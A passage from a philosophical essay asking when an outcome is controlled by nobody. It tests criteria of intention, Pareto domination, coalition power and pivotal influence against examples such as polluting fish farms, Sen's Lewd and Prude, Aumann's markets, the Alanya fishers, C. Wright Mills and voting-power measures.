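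People can even want an outcome, act to get it, and succeed without having steered towards it. In a fable by La Fontaine that Tieffenbach retells, a father tells his lazy sons that treasure is buried in his land. They dig everywhere and find nothing, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich. According to Tieffenbach, Marx explained the wealth of modern European countries similarly. Governments pursued gold because they mistakenly believed that prosperity depended on owning it, and the colonies they founded in the process opened new trade, which did make them rich.

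The philosopher John Searle imagined a group of businessmen who all want to help humanity. They learned at business school that they can best do this by pursuing their own profit, and each knows that the others are doing the same. Searle argued that they still don't act together. Tieffenbach concludes that an invisible hand can be at work even when everyone aims at the outcome, as long as they see it as the sum of their separate acts. If profit-seeking turned out to make humanity poorer, each businessman would have to find this out and change his behavior alone, and one man's change might achieve very little.

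Foreseeing an outcome is also different from aiming at it. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who starts a programme only because it will make money. He knows it will also have another effect, which he doesn't care about at all. The owner of a fishing fleet may be in the same position if she has read the scientists' forecasts that the stock will collapse and buys a larger boat anyway. She foresees the collapse, but she doesn't buy the boat to cause it.

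Tieffenbach proposes that invisible-hand explanations can apply even when participants know what their acts will jointly produce, as long as that result is not their reason for acting. The explanations would apply only to what the critic Leo Zaibert called societies of fools if they required that participants foresee nothing.

People may also come to approve of an outcome after it happens. Those who celebrate the end of slavery didn't cause it by celebrating, and if Millar was right, nobody who was trying to end it caused it either. Approval can still affect what happens next. Schelling mentions typewriter keyboards and the side of the road people drive on as arrangements that may arise without a plan and then perpetuate themselves until a concerted effort changes them. A country that could make that effort, but decides not to because it likes the arrangement, controls whether the arrangement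 continues, even though nobody controlled how it began.

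## Would everyone have preferred something else?

By the criterion of preference, if people keep an arrangement that all of them dislike, that proves nobody is in control. On this view, a Pareto-dominated outcome can't have had a controller, because any competent controller would have chosen the better alternative.

Much of the idea's appeal comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is also the source of the country of electric shocks. Alexander retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other, although everybody hates it. She answers, "Oh. Well, then stop." Alexander takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

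Alexander's story of a lake explains why they don't. A thousand identical fish farms share the lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. The other owners notice how well he is doing and switch theirs off too.

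| Farms with filters off | Profit of a farm with its filter off | Profit of a farm with its filter on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

The lake case is like the ten-producer game, but with more players who each do less harm. If one company owned all 1,000 farms, it would leave every filter on, because each filter would cost it $300 and save it $1,000. Since the filters are off, it is natural to conclude that nobody controls the lake.

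Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. If that means an owner counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents of his own, niceness wouldn't win on this lake. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 owners $1 each, which he would count as about $50, and he would still come out $249 ahead. He would leave the filter on only if he counted each of their dollars as at least about 30 cents. So the trap depends on what people want as well as on what filters cost.

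The argument from domination is reliable only if the alternative is better for the controller, so if we don't know who he is, it has to be better for everyone. An alternative that is better for some and worse for none may leave him no better off, and then he has no reason to choose it. Ingham's autocrat, who finds monetary policy dull, might leave a bad policy in place for years. The lake example meets this stricter condition, since each of the thousand owners would gain $700.

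### Dominated outcomes that somebody controls

Alexander's list of traps begins with the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both keep quiet, each gets one year in prison. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one.

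But the prosecutor controlled this outcome. He wanted two confessions and chose terms that would produce them. If we count him as a participant, the outcome is no longer dominated, because he would have been worse off if both suspects had kept quiet. Before concluding that nobody was in control, we have to check that we have counted everyone who influenced the result.

The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) describes a case with no prosecutor. Two people, Prude and Lewd, could read the only copy of a book that Prude considers obscene and Lewd doesn't. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

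| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each decides for himself what he reads. Prude would rather leave the book on the shelf than read it, and Lewd would rather read it than leave it there. So Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude did. If they switch to that arrangement, Prude is still free to put the book down. Lewd is then free to pick it up, which would make him the reader again.

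*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) says economists normally assume that when everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare is higher in the first. Sen proved that this principle conflicts with even a little personal liberty. He showed that no rule for turning individual preferences into a social choice can handle every possible set of preferences, always respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say on one personal matter each. The science site Mapping Ignorance reports a later theorem by the philosopher Hun Chung, which shows that the conflict can persist even when people are allowed to describe and understand the same events differently.

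One could object that the two readers are no more in control than the producers, since each controls only his own act, not the total. Perhaps they should make a deal. The Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a retelling in which they agree that Prude alone will read the book. But once Lewd has handed it over, Prude can get his first choice by leaving it unopened, so Lewd would have to watch him to make sure he read it. They might both find that worse than the present arrangement, in which case the deal they preferred was never really available.

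The objection is weaker if the readers chose the rule. Suppose they share a house, have agreed that each decides what he reads, and could together repeal the rule at any time. They know that for this book it gives a result they both dislike. They keep it because next month's book may be one that Prude loves and Lewd would like to throw out. We would miss this reason if we looked at only one book at a time. The two then control what gets read in the house, much as the three judges controlled an award that none of them thought was due.

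Controllers also make mistakes. The village council may build its bridge by the church and learn a year later that everyone would have been better off with a cheaper one by the mill, where nobody had thought to survey. A defender of the criterion can reply that a competent council would have surveyed the mill. But then the criterion depends mostly on competence, and someone can be in control without being competent. For example, a driver who takes a longer route because she hasn't looked at a map still controls the car.

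### Efficient prices that nobody sets

Even if some dominated outcomes have controllers, it might still be true that undominated outcomes always do. Markets are the standard reason to doubt it. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that the equilibrium of a competitive market is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative dominates it. The theorem assumes that:

- there is a market for everything people care about, and they know what they are trading;
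- every buyer and seller takes prices as given;
- nobody's activities help or harm others except through prices;
- some small change in what she has would always make a person better off.

The proof is short when people only exchange goods they already own. Suppose another way of sharing out the same goods would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who would be better off couldn't have afforded her new bundle at market prices, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as her old one. If it cost less, she could have bought it and used the change to make herself better off. So the new bundles cost more in total than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same in total, which means no such alternative exists.

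The traders in this proof look only at prices and their own bundles, and none of them is trying to make the market efficient. The lake, by contrast, violates the assumption about harm, because each farm's waste costs the other farms money and the polluter doesn't pay for it.

Economists had been assuming that traders take prices as given. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1964) pointed out in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that this could not be strictly true in their models, because when there are finitely many traders, each one's purchases have some influence on prices, however small. Aumann therefore imagined as many traders as there are points on a line. Changing a single point makes no difference to a total taken over the whole line, so a single trader has exactly no influence, although a coalition that makes up a positive fraction of the line has some.

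Aumann then asked what such coalitions could achieve. An allocation (a way of sharing out the goods) is in a market's "core" if no coalition could make all its members better off by withdrawing and trading only among themselves. In his market, the core consists of exactly the allocations that can result from competitive prices. He notes that Pareto optimality is a much weaker condition, because it requires this only of the coalition of all traders.

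Suppose 1,000 fishers have four fish each and 1,000 bakers have four loaves each. Each person's payoff is her number of fish times her number of loaves. If a fish costs one loaf, everybody trades two for two and gets a payoff of 4. Suppose instead that each fisher ends up with three fish and three loaves, and each baker with one of each, for payoffs of 9 and 1. This outcome is also undominated. But all the bakers could leave with half the fishers, taking the 2,000 fish and 4,000 loaves they started with. They could give each of those fishers 2.2 fish and 4.4 loaves, for a payoff of 9.68, and each baker 0.9 fish and 1.8 loaves, for a payoff of 1.62.

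At the competitive price of one loaf per fish, no coalition has a reason to walk out, so the price is efficient in this stronger sense too. In Aumann's market, nobody sets that price. *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) proves that such a market always has an equilibrium, even if some people would rather have all fish or all bread than some of each.

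Real markets approximate this to varying degrees. Aumann warned that his results don't apply where a participant is as conspicuous as General Motors, and a firm of that size may have some control over its prices. But the market shows that efficiency doesn't require a controller, or much else that we might value. If one woman owned all the fish and bread, that allocation would be undominated too, since feeding anyone else would leave her with less food.

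### Races with a winner

Outside markets, a ruinous outcome can be undominated just because one agent wins. Suppose three firms each have a business worth 30. Each may pay 10 to enter a race that every entrant is equally likely to win. The winner gains 30, and the other two firms lose their businesses whether they entered or not. If nobody enters, nothing changes.

A firm that enters the race alone makes 20. If the other two enter, a firm loses 30 by staying out and 20 on average by entering. Entering is also better if only one other firm enters, so all three do. The winner gains 20 and the other two lose 40 each.

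Before the race, all three firms would have preferred that nobody enter, because each expected to lose 20. Afterwards the winner no longer prefers that, so the race was dominated as a prospect but its result isn't. Nobody steered the firms into the race, and the winner got what it wanted much as a lottery winner does.

The same thing happens on the lake. While fewer than 300 farms have their filters off, those farms earn more than $700 each and would lose money if everyone filtered. When the 300th farm switches off its filter, each one's profit falls to exactly $700, and universal filtering becomes better for some and worse for none. The 300th owner did the same thing as the owner before him, for the same reason, which is a reason to doubt that domination marks the point at which nobody is in control.

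Payments between the owners would change the answer again. If only one farm pollutes, each of the other 999 owners could offer it 50 cents a month to run its filter. The polluter would then earn $1,199.50 instead of $999, and the others would each earn $699.50 instead of $699. So even the first disconnection leads to a dominated outcome if the thousand owners can arrange such a deal.

### Whose preferences, and when?

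All these comparisons take the participants as fixed. Aumann starts with a given set of traders with given preferences, and trading doesn't change either. Over longer periods, competition can change who participates and what they prefer.

Suppose every shopkeeper in a town would like all the shops to close on Sundays, but each opens because the others do. Over thirty years, the ones who mind most sell up, and people who like working on Sundays replace them. By the end, no shopkeeper wants the shops to close, even though nobody has taken control of Sunday opening.

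Alexander describes a more drastic case, in which some rats arrive on an island with plenty of food, live at leisure and make art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage more then survives better than the rest. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. The first rats would surely have preferred an island with art, but the last ones may not, since they descend from the rats that were most willing to give it up.

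Most of the later rats would also never have been born if the first couples had kept their families small, and it's unclear whether that would have been worse for them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If never being born counts as a loss, almost no history is dominated by one with different births, since somebody would always lose by the change. If we compare only the rats that would exist in both histories, there may be none left after enough generations.

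Asking only those who could have acted at the time is sensible for a fish farm or a race, but it can miss a slow change. Suppose each generation of rats spends one hour a week less making art than its parents did, and is content with that. No generation would choose differently, but if the first rats spent ten hours a week on art, their descendants ten generations later spend none, which the first rats would have hated. The criterion therefore has to specify whose preferences count and at what date, because the answer can depend on that choice.

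Where the participants and their wishes stay much the same, an outcome that is worse for everyone than some available alternative is good evidence that everyone had a reason to change course and something prevented it. This is a more limited conclusion than that nobody was in control. In the prison, a prosecutor kept the suspects apart, and in the readers' house the obstacle was a rule that the readers preferred to keep. On the lake, the owners can all see what would be better. Alexander has them sign a pact to run their filters, but one owner, Mike, refuses, and the others gradually start to envy his $999 a month.

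## Could some coalition have redirected it?

By the criterion of redirection, people control an outcome if some coalition of them could have brought about a different one, whether or not they tried. Mike's refusal costs each of the other 999 owners only $1 a month, and they could keep the lake nearly clean without him, so by this criterion they control it.

This test handles several cases that were problems for intention and preference. The three judges could have voted on damages directly, and the two readers could have repealed their house rule, so both groups controlled results they disliked. The producer who expanded to ruin the rest wasn't in control, since the group would have lost nearly as much without her.

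### What a coalition can guarantee

Game theorists describe the power of coalitions with an effectivity function, which records which sets of outcomes each coalition can force. A coalition can force a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that keeps the result within the set, whatever everyone else does. This definition does not depend on anyone's preferences. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg use effectivity functions in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) builds a formal logic on the same idea.

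In the village council, any six members can guarantee that the bridge is built or that it isn't, while any five can guarantee neither. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) calls these positions full control and full inability, and describes two between them. On a board that needs unanimous consent, each member can block a motion but can't pass one alone. Where several monitors can each trigger an emergency shutdown, none of them can guarantee that there won't be one.

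Like a member of that board, each of the ten producers can prevent universal restraint, by expanding, but can't bring it about alone. Even if nine hold back, the tenth can still expand, so only all ten together can guarantee that none does. Unlike a majority of the council, which can bind the minority, a group of producers can't bind any producer outside it.

Whether a coalition could have redirected the outcome therefore depends on how large a change was required. Any single producer could have cut the group's loss from 70 to 63. Five could have kept it to 35 or less, but only all ten together could have avoided it entirely.

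So far the coalition has had to choose a plan without knowing what the others will do. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) observed that what a coalition "can actually achieve" depends on how we define effectiveness, and he distinguished two kinds. A coalition is alpha-effective for a result if it has one plan that secures the result whatever the others do. It is beta-effective if, for each thing the others might do, it has some reply that secures the result. Because the reply may differ each time, the coalition has to know what the others are doing before it can choose the right one.

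Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives an example in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. If they dress at the same time, neither can guarantee that the shirts will match, but if one sees the other's shirt before she dresses, she can match it. Similarly, suppose five of the ten producers want exactly five of the ten to expand. If they choose without knowing what the others will do, and two of them expand, the total could be anything from two to seven. If they choose after seeing what the others did, they can always bring the total to five.

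Control as a loop of sensing and responding is closer to the second kind of effectiveness, as long as the coalition learns of the others' moves in time. But better information wouldn't help nine producers that want no expansion at all, because they have no way to cancel an expansion by the tenth.

A coalition may also be able to guarantee restraint without gaining by it. The table assumes that every producer outside the coalition expands.

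| Producers that restrain together | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves and expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −6 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | −5 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| 7 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 2 |

If three producers restrain together, each gets −7, the same as if everyone had expanded. A group needs at least four members to gain from restraint. With four, each member gains only 1, while each of the six outsiders gains 4. A member who left the group of four would get −4 instead of −6.

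These figures depend on what the outsiders do. Some theories of coalitions assume that outsiders harm the coalition as much as they can, while another assumes that each outsider does what is best for itself (Stamatopoulos, 2016). In this game the two assumptions give the same figures, because expanding is both an outsider's best choice and the one that does the most harm to everybody else.

### When everyone counts as a coalition

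The main difficulty with the criterion is the grand coalition, which includes everyone. Peleg's definition of an effectivity function requires that all the members of a society together be effective for every non-empty set of outcomes. This is a natural assumption, because when everyone cooperates, nobody is left to interfere, and together they can bring about anything their actions allow. But it means that the ten producers could all have held back, the fleets could have saved their fish, and the stars and zeros in Schelling's line could have alternated. By this criterion alone, people control almost every outcome they produce, and the goddess was right to tell the man "then stop", even though her advice was no use to him.

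A few outcomes are beyond any coalition's control. Pauly's logic assumes that once all the participants have chosen their actions, exactly one result follows. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops that assumption, so chance can also affect the result. If a change in sea temperature might kill the fish whatever the fleets do, even all the fleets together can't guarantee that the stock survives. This exception doesn't apply to the original case, in which the fleets' own boats destroyed the stock.

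The bare test also includes coalitions whose members could never have met. Everyone who writes English could start spelling "night" as "nite" tomorrow, so on this test they jointly control the spelling. Where people gave up foraging for farming over many generations, the coalition would include some who died centuries before others were born. They had no way to agree on anything, yet under this test they count as a coalition just as eleven people in a council chamber do.

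### Coalitions that can organise

An obvious repair, which game theory also supports, is to count only coalitions whose members could have organised themselves. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town with two railway stations. They have two joint strategies that guarantee a meeting: both go to the north station, or both go to the south station. But if they can't telephone, they may go to different stations. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* deals with games like this, in which a winning strategy may be unavailable because the members of a coalition can't coordinate.

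Larger groups face more obstacles. Their members have to know of one another and be able to communicate. They have to agree on a plan, which is hard if each plan favours different members, and they need a way to enforce it if members could gain by breaking it. They have to do this before it is too late to change the outcome.

Philosophers have discussed similar conditions when asking whether a crowd can have duties. Several strangers who see a cyclist trapped under a car may be able to lift the car together, even though they weren't a group beforehand. Felix Pinkert, in "What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do" (2014), argues that people without any organisation are sometimes able to do something together, either immediately or after taking steps that put them in a position to do it. Holly Lawford-Smith, however, argues in "What 'We'?" (2015) that it is a mistake to attribute obligations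 to uncoordinated groups, and that we should try to build better people or better groups instead.

Pinkert's view seems more useful for judging control. If only existing organisations counted, a country's citizens would have no control over whether a law stayed until they formed a party to repeal it, even if they could easily form one. Lawford-Smith's caution still applies, because a group that hasn't formed can't yet do what it could do once formed, and forming it may take most of the effort.

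Sometimes an organisation that could redirect the outcome already exists. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. According to the report, players wouldn't take up helmets by individual choice, because some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Helmets, it said, would spread only through fear of such injuries or through a compulsory rule. The National Hockey League had the power to make such a rule throughout the next ten years, while most players went without helmets. In 1979 it required them for players entering the league.

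The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had to do more of the organising themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom describes their case in *Governing the Commons* (1990), using research by Fikret Berkes. About a hundred fishers worked from small boats, and by the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots. About half of them belonged to the local cooperative, whose members began to experiment with rules and found a system that worked after more than ten years of trial and error.

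Each September the fishers list all licensed fishers, including those outside the cooperative, and every usable fishing spot. The spots are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish on their way to the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Each boat then moves one place east every day from September to January, and one place west every day from January to May, so that everyone gets a fair chance at the migrating fish.

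The system needs hardly any policing. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early in the morning. If he finds someone else's net in the water, he has good reason to complain, and so do the others to support him. The fishers settle most disputes in the coffeehouse.

Alanya meets the conditions well. The fishers knew one another, they had somewhere to talk, and breaches were easy to see. They also had some help from the state, because national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the fishers deposited their list with the mayor and the police. Their rotation settled who fishes where, but it doesn't in itself limit how many fish the boats take. Alanya is therefore better evidence that fishers can stop fighting over fishing spots than that they can stop a stock from collapsing.

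The ten producers could enforce an agreement in a similar way if they cared about more than the current year and could see who had expanded. Suppose four of them agree to restrain, and agree that if one breaks the agreement, the other three will expand from the next year on. A producer that keeps the agreement gets −6 every year, while one that breaks it gets −4 in the first year and −7 each year after. Over three years both choices total −18, and over any longer period breaking the agreement is worse.

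An agreement among all ten would be easier to keep, because a producer that broke it would gain 2 in the first year and then drop to −7 in the second. In both cases, the agreement can hold only if no producer knows which year will be the last, since the threat would not deter anyone in the final year.

### Fate and default

The sociologist C. Wright Mills applied similar conditions to history in *The Causes of World War III* (1958), excerpted on the teaching site *C.Wright Mills On*. He wrote that an event is caused by fate when it is the "summary and unintended result of innumerable decisions of innumerable men". Each decision has only a minute effect. His model is the classic capitalist market, where countless entrepreneurs and consumers gradually reshape the economy without any of them deciding what it should become.

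For Mills, an event is fate if it is beyond the control of any group of people compact enough to identify, powerful enough for its decisions to have consequences, and in a position to foresee those consequences and so be held accountable for them.

In Mills's definition, compactness covers some of what a coalition's members need to organise, and power is close to effectivity, but foresight is a further condition. The chemical companies that made the gases that damaged the ozone layer were few enough to identify and could have stopped at any time, but they had no reason to until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in 1974. Under Mills's definition, the damage up to then was fate, even though a fairly small coalition had the power to prevent it. This seems right if control requires being able to sense what is happening as well as change it.

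Mills thought that fate mattered more in some societies than in others. Where the means of power are simple and scattered, history drifts without anyone directing it, even though people make all of it. But a few people can change the conditions under which most others live if the means of power are centralised.

*The Power Elite* (Mills, 1956) describes such a change in the United States. From Jefferson to Lincoln, the elite was at most a loose coalition, and no group controlled any centralised means of power. After the Civil War, corporations grew until J. P. Morgan's financial interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 companies. By the 1950s, Mills believed, a coalition of corporate executives, military commanders and politicians made the most important national decisions. He called the alliance uneasy and said its members came together only on some issues and in crises. He didn't think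 it was a conspiracy, and he thought blaming all of history on villains was as much an evasion as attributing all of it to drift.

By 1958 Mills thought that war and peace depended on the elites of two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union. In his view, the powerful could decide, or decline to decide, events that seemed overwhelming to the powerless. He accused elites of "objective default" if they had the means to make history but still described their situation as fate. They could be guilty of this without wanting an arms race. Ingham would say they controlled the arms race, as the bored autocrat controls monetary policy.

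Mills is rather quick to treat the choices of two elites as one decision. Each government could have halted its own weapons programme, but only the two together could guarantee that both stopped. For that they needed an agreement that each could check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. So five years after Mills's book, the elites redirected the part of the race that they could monitor from a distance. This supports his charge for that part, but the rest is harder to judge.

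The political scientist Robert Dahl made a more general objection in "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model" (1958). He argued that writers on ruling elites confuse a group that has a high potential for control with one that rules. A group's effectiveness also depends on its potential for unity. If generals and executives could dominate a country by acting together but can't agree on what to do, their combined power shows little about who decides.

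Mills also addressed people outside the elite, such as scientists who said that if they refused some work, others would do it. He answered that those who refuse openly may lead others to refrain quietly and may begin a professional code. On this view, a refusal that has no effect by itself can still help form a coalition that could bring about change.

In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown draws similar distinctions among structural injustices, which result from many people's ordinary conduct within the rules of their society. The philosopher Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives the example of Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or official has treated her wrongly. McKeown calls a structural injustice pure if nobody has the power to correct it, avoidable if some agents could change it but don't,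 and deliberate if those who could change it keep it going because they benefit.

Pure injustice corresponds roughly to Mills's fate, and avoidable injustice to default. Deliberate injustice gives us a reason to ask who gains when somebody calls an outcome fate. Suppose one cannery buys everything the fishing fleets catch, and could save the stock by capping its purchases. If the owner sees the danger but never gets round to setting a cap, the collapse is avoidable. If he sets no cap because a glut keeps fish cheap, it is deliberate. He may tell the fleets that market forces are to blame in both cases. Since he could have redirected the outcome in both, we have to look at what he intended to tell them apart.

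### How able is able enough?

A critic may say that the repair only moves the vagueness from "control" to "able to organise". Almost any group could organise with enough time and money. If the fishers of Alanya were able to organise before they tried, it is unclear why fishers elsewhere weren't, and if the Alanya fishers weren't able either, it is unclear how they managed it. We may only be calling groups able once they have succeeded, in which case we can't apply the criterion in advance. Assadi's account is open to the same objection, because it depends on what the dominant actors could have reached by bargaining.

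One reply is that ability comes in degrees. Pablo Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's "Political Feasibility" (2012) distinguishes whether something is feasible at all from how feasible it is. In "Understanding Political Feasibility" (2013), Lawford-Smith makes the degree of feasibility depend on how likely people would be to succeed if they tried. Because this assumes that people try, Mike can't argue that not wanting to run his filter makes him unable to.

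We can also estimate this likelihood before we know the result. Ostrom compares Alanya with two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where larger and more divided groups of fishers had failed to agree on effective rules. Someone who knew how many fishers each place had and how much their interests differed would have had some reason to think agreement was more likely in Alanya.

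The number of people who must act together is the easiest part to measure. Four of the ten producers can gain by restraining together. On the lake, if *k* farms run their filters, each of those farms earns *k* − 300 dollars a month, so at least 301 owners would have to act together for any of them to gain. By this measure alone, a handful of AI developers would form a coalition more easily than the farm owners would.

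*Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (2001) assumes, as is usual, that a group never loses power by growing. This is reasonable in a theory that ignores the effort of organising, because the old members can still do whatever they could before. The assumption may be false once that effort is counted, since each new member is one more person to persuade and watch.

Organising also costs something, and the cost can create the same kind of trap as the original game. Suppose it costs 20 to draw up an agreement among the ten producers and pay an inspector to enforce it, and the agreement is worth 7 to each producer. No producer would pay the 20 alone, and two wouldn't split it at 10 each. Three could split it for less than 7 each, so at least three producers must agree to share the cost before all ten can organise.

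This need not lead to an endless regress, because each step here involves fewer people than the last, and three producers may be able to settle the matter in one conversation. If the agreement cost 5, a single producer would gain by paying for all of it. If it cost more than 70, it would cost more than it was worth, and no outcome the producers could actually get would dominate the loss any longer.

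The third measure is time. In the flash crash of 2010, trading firms had minutes to react, too little time to find one another and agree to stop selling. But the Chicago exchange where stock-index contracts were traded had set up a mechanism beforehand to halt trading automatically. According to the American regulators' report, it did so for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. Who could have redirected an outcome therefore depends on the date from which we ask. If the fish at Alanya had been five years from collapse when the fishers began to experiment, their rules would have come too late.

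These measures concern how hard it is to form a coalition. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, instead measure how much a coalition can secure once it has formed. They give each outcome a score between 0 and 1, and a coalition's effectivity is the highest score it can guarantee whatever the others do. If the score is the share of producers that restrain, then four producers out of ten are effective to degree 0.4, and all ten to degree 1. The coalition that is easiest to form can often secure the least.

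If ability comes in degrees, so does control by nobody, and some cases will have no clear answer. Size, cost and time can also support different answers, and there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other. That may not matter much when we compare similar cases, such as German and English spelling. In 1996 the governments of the German-speaking countries agreed to reform German spelling. Many writers objected, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* returned to the old spelling in 2000, and the authorities revised the new rules in 2006. Neither the ministers nor the newspapers got exactly the spelling they wanted, but English has no body that could attempt such a reform. German spelling is therefore under more control than English spelling.

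## Does any participant make a difference?

Perhaps a group controls an outcome only through each member's ability to affect it. Under the difference-making criterion, control is diffuse if each participant could have changed the outcome alone, and nobody is in control if none could.

This test gets both of the original cases wrong. Any one producer could have reduced the group's loss, while no council member could have stopped the bridge alone, so the producers would count as being in control and the council would not. The test does agree with how people talk, since those who think events are out of anyone's hands often say that nothing they do makes a difference.

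If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been six to five instead of seven to four. Each of the remaining six supporters would then have been pivotal, because changing her vote alone would have changed the result. By this criterion, the council would gain control over the bridge by losing one vote in favor of it.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

A defender can reply that we should measure influence before anyone votes. A council member is pivotal if the other ten split five to five. If those ten vote at random, 252 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of votes are even splits, so her chance of being pivotal is about 0.25. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, call this the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power. It assumes that the other voters decide independently and are each equally likely to vote either way.

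For a large odd number of voters *n*, the chance is approximately √(2/(π*n*)). The formula gives 0.24 for eleven voters and about 0.0008, or one in 1,250, for 1,000,001 voters. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, a voter's chance falls only to a tenth of what it was.

Real voters don't toss coins, however. Suppose each of the 1,000,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of favouring the proposal. A voter's chance of being pivotal is then about one in 10⁹⁰. If instead the level of support is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, her chance is about one in 100,000, because the other million voters could produce roughly 100,000 totals, all about equally likely, and only one of them is a tie.

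The same people vote under the same rule each time, and any 500,001 of them can decide the result. The chances differ because an observer knows different things about the voters' opinions, so the chances seem a poor guide to whether the electorate is in control.

Ingham and Kolodny describe a case with no uncertainty. A jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters holds repeated plebiscites on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes and every black voter votes no. No voter has any chance of casting a decisive vote, but the white voters as a group decide every plebiscite, since the proposal would fail if they all voted against it. By the criterion of difference-making, nobody would control white supremacy there.

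Voters can also make a difference by persuading others. *What does it mean to have an equal say?* quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used "impact" for what a person achieves through her own opinion alone and "influence" for a wider power that includes persuading others. If one of the bridge's seven supporters had persuaded two of the others to vote for it, the bridge depended on her, because it would otherwise have lost by five to six. But a council that voted in secret without any discussion would still have decided whether to build a bridge.

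### Shares in a unanimous vote

If all eleven members vote for the bridge, no one is pivotal, though together they plainly decided. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2004) deals with such cases by finding *k*, the smallest number of other changes that would make an agent pivotal. The agent's degree of responsibility is then 1/(*k* + 1). Here, five other members would have to switch before one more could stop the bridge, so each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

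| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Responsibility of each winning voter | Sum over the winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The losing voters have a degree of 0, since they didn't cause the result. The winners' degrees don't add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the measure, warns that it "does not act like probability at all".

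The measure gives every member of a unanimous council some part in the decision, but it does the same for the producers. The group loses at least 35 whenever five or more producers expand. When all ten expand, five others would have to hold back before one producer's choice could keep the loss below 35. Each producer therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 for that loss, the same as a member of the unanimous council, whereas a measure of control would distinguish the two cases.

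Chockler and Halpern didn't design "degree of responsibility" to measure control. They deliberately leave out intentions and possible alternative actions, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also apply the measure to computer programs, whose states can contribute to a result without aiming at it. If a program must reach a certain condition at least once, and reaches it in three of its states, each of those states has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. An engineer can infer from this that the program could lose two of them and still work.

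Some theorists still think that contributing without being decisive is a kind of power. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) argues that someone can play a causal role without making a difference. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a blog post about Arash Abizadeh's measure of voting power, concludes that there is power in numbers. Members of a permanent minority would have less power than other voters even if all votes had the same weight.

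Ingham and Kolodny doubt that partial credit supports this conclusion. In their plebiscite, a white voter who votes yes shares the victory with 2,000,000 others. A black voter who voted yes would share it with 2,000,001, so she could have almost as much credit as he has.

One could answer that if this white voter had opposed white supremacy, other white voters probably would have too, because the same upbringing shaped them all. Ingham and Kolodny reply with the case of Jones, who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. If he hadn't prayed, that would have been because the forecast was dry, and it probably wouldn't have rained, but he still has no power over the weather. To find out what someone can do, we have to hold the past fixed and change only that person's act.

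### Influence without direction

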